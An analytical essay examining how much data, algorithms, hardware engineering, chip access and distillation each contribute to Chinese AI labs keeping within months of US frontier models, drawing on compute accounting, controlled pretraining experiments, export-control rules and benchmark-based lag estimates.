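# Data, algorithms and hardware as sources of Chinese frontier AI progress

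## The question and the terms

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their best models trail the strongest American ones by months, even though the companies have far less computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. US export controls, in force since 2022, worsen the shortage by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. For a decade, more computing has been the most dependable way to get a better model, which suggests that a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing should fall well behind.

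Chinese developers make up most of the difference, and they may do so in several ways. They may have better training data and algorithms, or engineering that gets more work out of each chip. They may also use chips that the usual counts miss, because smugglers brought them in or Chinese firms rent them abroad, or they may train their models on the outputs of American ones. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the likely answer is a combination of these. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle how much each contributes, which matters for policy because chip controls strongly affect some of these sources and barely affect others.

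### How training works

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts with more or less random parameters. The training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would make that token more probable, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

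Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a run is its training compute. A common approximation, which the experimenters behind *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) use for their own accounts, is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. For OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests, the same essay offers a figure ten times higher and calls it speculative.

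In a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula counts only the parameters that a token passes through. Much of the network is divided into parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore hold as much as a very large network while using only as much computation per token as a much smaller one. In DeepSeek-R1, N is 37 billion, a small fraction of the model's total parameters. Chan notes that Chinese labs have relied heavily on this design.

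In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers and then, increasingly, let it learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check scores them (for example, by testing whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right), and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A task together with its check is called a reinforcement learning environment. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that until recently most language models used about 100 times more computing in pre-training than in post-training, and that new techniques for "reasoning models" began to change the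 ratio around September 2024. This shift limits the available evidence, because most published measurements of efficiency cover only pre-training.

In the policy debate, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Specialists often reserve the term for training a student model to reproduce the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. Epoch AI calls the broader usage inaccurate because customers of a closed American model mostly receive finished text, but that usage still persists in company complaints and congressional hearings.

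### Counting the computing

The training compute of a run is the product of four quantities:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and because hardware fails during runs.

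Two labs can spend the same number of operations and get models of very different quality. To bring that into the account, an earlier Epoch AI essay on software progress uses a second product:

Effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

The efficiency gain of a new training recipe over an old one is the training compute the old recipe needs to reach a given capability, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same capability. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The result depends on how capability is measured, because a recipe tuned to one benchmark can have an enormous gain on that benchmark and only a modest one overall.

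We can use these two lines to classify each explanation. Chip access means getting more chips, by purchase, stockpiling, smuggling or rental. The hardware route means raising utilisation or usable speed on the chips a company already has. The data and algorithm route raises the efficiency gain. Distillation does too, but another company has paid for much of the work.

In a hypothetical case, a leading lab trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 30% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor with 10,000 of the same chips, running for the same time at the same utilisation, uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

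The competitor's engineers first rewrite the low-level code so that the chips wait less, and utilisation rises from 30% to 45%. That is a factor of 1.5. Next they store most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. A chip with the right circuits can do twice as many operations per second in the shorter format, so the factor is at most 2, and in practice less, because some steps need the longer format to keep training stable and because waiting on the network does not halve along with the arithmetic. With the full factor of 2 the competitor reaches 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What remains is

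10 ÷ (1.5 × 2) ≈ 3.3

The lab must either make up this factor of 3.3 with better data, better algorithms or its rival's outputs, or train for 333 days, by which time the leader would have trained a newer model.

These figures assume that the leader does not improve its own methods. If the leader also adopts the 8-bit format, the remaining factor rises from 3.3 back to 6.7, and if it copies the faster code as well, the factor returns to ten. Epoch AI therefore tests every proposed explanation by how much more it helps a lab with little computing than a lab with a lot, since a technique closes the gap only to that extent. Many explanations fail this test. Chan points out that American labs and chipmakers are also moving to shorter number formats. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, which makes them easy to copy.

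Some improvements even widen the gap between labs with different amounts of compute. An improvement is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with training compute. Epoch AI reports an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If two labs train LSTMs at those scales, the larger lab has a 30-fold lead in compute. After both switch to the Transformer, its lead grows to about 120-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each lab's results.

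The same accounting can convert a gap in computing into a frontier lag, the time between the leading model reaching some level of capability and the followers reaching it. The essay on software progress gives a best guess that better data and algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a lab with one tenth of the leader's computing and equally good methods would reach the leader's present level in a year without adding any chips. At fiftyfold it would take about seven months, and at twofold more than three years. A lag of several months may therefore be less strange than it first looks, but that depends on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. The calculation also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, and how Chinese labs came by such methods is a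 large part of what needs explaining.

A tenfold gap in computing budgets need not mean a tenfold gap in any single training run. Anthropic's bill covers all its computing, and labs use chips to serve customers and test ideas as well as for the final training run of a released model. According to Epoch AI, these tests, or experiment compute, account for most of what AI labs spend on computing.

### Where data, algorithms and hardware overlap

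The tidy way to sort techniques is by the quantity that each one changes. In practice many change two.

Mixture of experts counts as an algorithm because it lowers the number of operations needed for a given capability. But a lab may choose it because of its chips, since a design that needs little arithmetic per token is worth more where arithmetic is scarce. The design also sends heavy traffic between chips, as tokens travel to the experts that process them, and without good networking code the chips sit idle and utilisation drops. The saving is therefore classed as algorithmic, but achieving it in practice depends on hardware engineering. Shorter number formats also involve both algorithms and hardware. They raise usable speed, but Chan cites research in which very short ones made the model worse, which lowers the efficiency gain.

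*Pretraining progress is mostly data* complicates the sorting further. It credits data with more of the measured gain than model design, but warns against concluding that the design work was unimportant. It says much of that work made larger amounts of computing usable by keeping big training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Its examples include mixture of experts and FlashAttention, a faster routine for the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. FlashAttention computes the same result in less time, so an experiment that counts operations by the formula 6 × N × D cannot detect the gain, however useful it is to a lab that is short of chips.

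Data is not a clean category either, because it overlaps with hardware. Data engineering includes collecting and filtering text, but also rewriting it and generating new material, which a model does on chips. *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl's position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, cites reported efficiency gains of six to nine times from curation, filtering and synthetic data. It advises open projects to put 80% or more of their development computing into data work. A project that followed this advice would make better data mostly by using more computing, and very little of that computing would be counted in the finished model's training compute. Reinforcement learning also uses computing to make data. The June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, treats it as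 a way of producing synthetic data: the lab generates large numbers of attempts, keeps those that pass the check, and trains on them.

A lab that distills Claude by training on its answers acquires data that was computed on Anthropic's chips, at a price per token far below the cost of developing such a model. Whether to call this a data advantage or borrowed computing is partly a matter of taste, but the distinction matters for export controls because a lab can obtain the answers without obtaining any chips.

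### The rival explanations and the export controls

*The data black hole* argues that the speed at which laggards catch up suggests data is the main driver of progress, since outsiders can extract data from a model through its public interface but not training tricks or design details. The weakness in this argument is that methods also spread. Epoch AI recounts that after OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, with little public information to go on.

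Those who put hardware ingenuity first argue that a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to be inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese progress, if DeepSeek's figures for its training costs are accurate. In The Decoder's July 2026 report *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Google DeepMind employee Anika Somaia says that Moonshot AI also responded to a lack of chips, by building its own software stack, Mooncake.

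The analysis firm SemiAnalysis puts chip access first, at least in its latest work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Epoch AI similarly holds that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has.

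Anthropic is the most prominent proponent of the distillation explanation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports the company's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised copying of this kind. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it. Anthropic sells the models in question and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in the answer. In its policy paper on the year 2028, Anthropic goes beyond the claim about copying and calls for limits on Chinese access to computing as well as on distillation.

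People move between these camps. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and a co-author of *No Red Flags*, credited Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to a talented small team and strong research on reinforcement learning, model design and data. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. About a week earlier, his firm had described Chinese labs as having too little computing power to reach the frontier. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind whom The Decoder also quotes, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

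The export controls require a US government licence to supply China with advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and Washington has widened the list several times since 2022 (CSIS, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). Since January 2026, officials have judged applications for some mid-range chips case by case. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends licensing to chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

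The controls restrict two terms in the accounting, the number of chips and the peak speed of each. They do not restrict utilisation. Nor do they restrict published algorithms or training data, a gap that Hampton (2025) was early to point out in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* Hampton also noted that this gap might be smaller than it seems, because developers need computing power to test whether a new algorithm works.

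## Controlled experiments on data and model design

Any two released models differ in data, design and computing power, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused a difference in performance. Researchers who train their own models can change one factor and hold the others fixed. Several groups have done this for pre-training, though mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

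The most direct experiment is a pretraining study published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, which attributed more of the measured gain to data than to model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus, a large collection of training text. A recipe covers the network's layout, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the American institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which its makers filtered from general web crawls using a program trained to recognise useful text.

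The experimenters trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so they tried several splits at each budget and kept the best. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

To measure the efficiency gain, or compute multiplier, they compared curves of score against training compute for the 2019 and 2025 corpora. They took the 2019 curve's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP, found the smallest amount of compute at which the 2025 curve reached it, and divided the first amount by the second. The ratio was 12.0, so training on the 2025 corpus took only about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match that score. The same comparison between the 2019 and 2025 recipes gave 3.7. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the multiplier corresponds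 to the horizontal distance between the curves, so it depends on the score at which it is measured unless the curves are parallel.

At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the team ran all 49 combinations once each. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each corpus accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. A better corpus therefore raised the score of an old recipe about as much as that of a new one. The product of the two headline multipliers is 44, which overstates the joint gain about threefold. When the team compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years.

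The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, an early corpus that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES has few questions on those subjects. The experimenters expect that different data would do better on tests of coding or problem-solving, and that the multipliers would differ.

The largest budget in the experiments, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is tiny by commercial standards. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model of roughly 300 million parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 400,000 times as much compute. The experimenters suspect that small models gain more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste, while mediocre text does little harm to a very large model. Small runs also understate the value of design work that makes large runs possible, such as the features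 of OLMo-2 that keep training stable. The experimenters tuned little besides the learning rate, so the figure for recipes is more uncertain than its error bars indicate.

The study also leaves out much of what a modern lab does with data. Most of its corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers did not test material written by paid experts, ways of generating synthetic data, or any post-training, although they believe much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

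### Whether data still matters at larger scale

Better data also produces sizeable gains in larger experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a paper about a small addition to the Transformer called a Canon layer, cites Nvidia runs that trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and varied only the corpus. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the Patel study. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC, 57.0 with a corpus called DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. This 7-point spread is larger than the gain from the Canon layer on the same tests, even though all three corpora are recent and carefully filtered.

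According to the paper, Nemotron-CC probably leads because its makers had a language model rewrite many of the documents. In earlier experiments by the Canon team, a model often could not answer a question about a fact it had read 100 times in identical words, but could after reading the fact in varied wordings. If rewriting explains the lead, the Patel study may understate what data work can achieve, because it did not explore methods of generating text.

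*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, measures the gain from data selection alone. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen benchmarks and, by default, keeps the top tenth. The researchers trained more than 500 models, most with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. On average, models trained on the selected text needed 4.7 times less compute to match those trained on the unfiltered pool. The multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, but only 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Selection seems to work best when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents that a filter can find.

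Part of that gain came from trading away other abilities. On 39 other benchmarks that the researchers had not used in the selection, the specialised model scored 44.2, about two points below a model trained on an ordinary filtered corpus. When they selected data for those 39 benchmarks instead, the resulting model still matched or beat the ordinary-corpus model on the original ten. Better data can therefore bring broad improvement, but a multiplier measured on a few tests, such as the factor of 12, partly reflects how well the corpus suits those tests.

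The best amount of filtering also changed with scale. The Apple researchers fitted a formula,

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is training compute. In their runs and projections, the best choice rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took this to its limit. They trained models on small random samples of Common Crawl, with and without five standard filters, and let the models read the text many times over. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter at all.

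Mohri and colleagues project that training on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pre-training runs. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck. If the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale, it helps a lab with few chips more than one with many, and so narrows the gap between them. Nobody has measured how much the benefit differs between runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

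### Model design and scale

The best-known experiments on model design suggest that efficiency gains came from different sources. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time to see how much worse the model became.

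Most of the well-known improvements were small. A newer activation function, the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships, made training about 17% more efficient. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, changes to the learning rate schedule by less than 5%, and a better arrangement of the layers that keep numbers within a stable range by 87%. The improvements also overlapped. When the team reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, rather than the 3.43 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the mismatch makes the engine look worse than it was in its own day.

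With additions from the literature, all this came to less than a hundredfold gain, far short of 22,000. The team therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of budgets and measured the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next token better. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however good the model, since no one can predict text perfectly. The exponent a shows how quickly extra compute helps. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

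The growing advantage follows from those two exponents. If we set the losses equal and solve for the compute the LSTM needs, the Transformer's efficiency gain is proportional to

C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the compute used by the Transformer. Every tenfold increase in C thus multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. This roughly matches the measured rise from 6.3× to 26× over a thirtyfold increase in scale. A revised version of the paper raises the lower figure to 7.9×.

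The other scale-dependent change was in how labs divided compute between model size and training data. Until 2022 many followed a rule from OpenAI researchers, known as Kaplan scaling, that put most of any extra compute into more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The old rule wastes little compute at moderate scale, but the waste grows in very large runs because models become increasingly too large for the amount of text they are trained on.

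Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and calculated a total gain of 21,400×. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of nearly 10. Their product is about 8,000, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. Measured in logarithms, the usual way to divide up a product, the two changes account for 91% of the gain.

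Extrapolating this far is fragile. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the projection extends them by a further factor of more than a million, which Epoch AI also criticises. For 2023, the original paper gives a total gain of 6,930×, and the revision lowers it to 3,360×. The revision also shows that if the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The growth measured within the experiments is much more reliable than any of these totals.

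Even if the large totals are right, they are of little use for comparing present rivals, because they measure modern Transformers against LSTMs, which no leading lab in either country now uses for its main language models. The paper shows that the result depends strongly on this starting point. It treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, so a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows no growth in efficiency beyond that initial factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, but rapid growth when measured against LSTMs. Scale dependence still matters to labs short of chips, which may be unable to test or exploit the next change whose benefits grow with scale.

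### What a test on fixed text leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model in their scaling experiments on the same web corpus, C4, and measured loss on text held out from it. Holding the data fixed is a sound way to compare two network designs, but it means the experiments cannot measure progress in data.

Rerunning the experiment with several corpora and comparing their losses would not help either. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality, so models tested on their own training corpora are not comparable. Testing them all on one fixed text favours whichever corpus most resembles that text. Training on a corpus full of textbooks may make a model worse at predicting forum chatter but much better at answering science questions. For this reason, the Patel study used benchmark scores,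 although they are noisier.

For data, Gundlach and colleagues had to rely on others' measurements. They cite the DCLM project, which claimed a tenfold gain for its own corpus but found most common web corpora within a factor of three of one another. In the original paper, the gains they could account for from 2012 to 2023 fell short of the 22,000× estimate by a factor of 3.18. They suggested that data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations might explain the gap. With the revised total, the gap is a factor of about 6.5.

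Readers drew opposite conclusions from this. Some took the study as evidence that most algorithmic progress is data progress, while another inferred that data had contributed at most a factor of three in eleven years. A co-author replied that neither the paper's method nor its results supported such claims. The team had not claimed that data must fill the gap, or that it could explain improvements in capability more broadly. The study measured loss, and researchers do not understand well how loss relates to task performance. The co-author thought many specific changes had produced many specific differences in what models can do, which are hard to measure in a single unit.

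### The case that algorithmic progress is data progress

Before the Patel study appeared, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for the improvement that remains after counting compute. He wrote that forecasters should treat data as a third ingredient alongside compute and algorithms, and that much of the progress they credit to algorithms comes from data. One of his examples is Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are almost identical to those of Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in 2023, but it performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and more closely matched to the abilities that people test.

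Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average scores on intelligence tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may well do better on questions about old internet forums, but nobody tests models on those. Millidge also points out that two suppliers of human-made training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had annual revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from the large AI labs.

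Millidge acknowledged that he was arguing from experience without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also does not hold compute fixed, because a larger corpus means more training compute for a model of a given size. He proposed a cleaner test: training an old and a new recipe on old and new data with the same budget. The Patel study was nearly such a test at small scale, and the result favoured data, as Millidge had predicted.

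*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and hardware-specific engineering for 2.5. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Even so, his 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are not far from the 12.0 and 3.7 that the Patel experimenters later measured over almost the same period.

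One critic of the data view, who had debated the question with Patel, notes that AI companies spend far more on researchers and experiment compute than on human-made data. The critic estimates that holding each company's spending on human-made data at about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than 25%. This is evidence against the importance of buying data, but not against the importance of better filtering or automatically generated tasks, which the critic classes as research.

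Epoch AI thinks that data explains much of the gain but doubts that it explains all of it. If software efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. No measured combination of filtering and curation has produced a gain close to that size. Synthetic data and distillation might add more, but some studies that try to exclude models trained in these ways still find very fast progress. However, models improved over the year before Epoch AI's essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent improvements, which need ever larger training runs.

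Another objection is that the experiments on model design tested too few designs. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes written largely with Anthropic's Claude, lists techniques in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They include networks with hundreds of small experts, a way to compress a model's memory of earlier text, and Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that the reply credits with a twofold gain on its own. An author of the Gundlach paper agreed that such techniques were important contributors but said they fell outside the period it studied, which ended in 2023. The experiments therefore missed many of the design changes for which Chinese labs are best known.

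### What carries over to Chinese labs

These experiments show that data can produce gains that are significant relative to a tenfold shortage of compute, at least in small models and on common tests. But none of them used a Chinese lab's private corpus or its full recipe, so they cannot show how much of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's progress came from data. American labs are working on data too, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

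There is direct evidence that Chinese developers are good at curating training data. The newest corpus in the Patel study, Ultra-FineWeb, comes from the team behind the Chinese model MiniCPM4. The team filtered two public collections down to about a trillion tokens of English and 120 billion of Chinese (*Ultra-FineWeb*, 2025). *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports the team's own tests, in which a model with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 45.9 on English benchmarks after training on Ultra-FineWeb, against 42.3 after training on FineWeb, the source of the English part. But the corpus is public, so American labs can use it too, and any lasting advantage would have to come from data that a lab keeps private.

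An older case shows how hard it is to identify such an advantage from outside. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a sentence completion test with about a tenth of their compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* presented this as a large efficiency gain that did not depend on distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, and that better data could explain the whole gain, though so could unpublished methods or better tuning. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had neither DeepMind's corpus nor its full recipe, and they face the same difficulty with Qwen3. Separating the effects of data and recipe would require training one model with a standard recipe on Alibaba's corpus and another with Alibaba's recipe on a standard corpus,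 using the same compute for both.

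## Comparisons of released models and computing budgets

Outsiders can test finished models and estimate how much computing went into each, though they cannot retrain Qwen3 on Meta's data. Together, these measurements indicate how far Chinese models trail and how much of the gap could be due to computing power.

### Measuring a frontier lag

To calculate a lag, evaluators need a score that stays informative for years. No single benchmark provides one, because the best models soon score close to 100% on it. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simple version. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model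 solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

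The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because some separate models of similar ability much better than others.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) uses the ECI to estimate how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, lags behind the US frontier. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models give a lag of 6.1 months. The score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the ends of that interval roughly match GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so the lag could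 be anywhere from about three to seven months.

These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower can take much longer than that to reach the leader's present level. From the trend lines, scaling01 projects that Chinese developers will need 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Mythos Preview doesn't affect Kimi K3's measured lag, because K3 scores well below it. A leader can therefore pull further ahead without changing the measured lag until the follower releases its next model.

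### The published figures

From 2023 to December 2025, American companies made every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lagged an average of four months behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. The average covers releases since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 ECI points. The open group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the drop from seven months to four is not evidence that Chinese labs were catching up. When Epoch AI compared open and closed models in October 2025, it found a lag of three months and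 7 points, so the gap between those two groups had grown slightly.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 55. That put it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Second place does not show how far behind in time the model is, because that depends on when the leader passed a given score, not on how many competitors have passed it since.

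Lags on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July and found it significantly below the newest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, so cybersecurity is not a uniquely weak area.

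### One model, several lags

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the choice of countries or dates. Three Chinese models from 2026 have lag estimates on both the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and a broader set of tests. yaroslavvb calculated two of the index lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by finding the earliest closed model with the same score. The other lags come from scaling01, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2.

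| Model and release | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 months (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01, using the ECI) |

According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. These skills are commercially useful, and labs can improve them quickly with reinforcement learning because automatic checks can score the attempts. Projections differ between indexes as much as the lags do: scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never catching up on the ECI.

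Developers' own reports make the lag look shorter still. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, its own difficult mathematics benchmark, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

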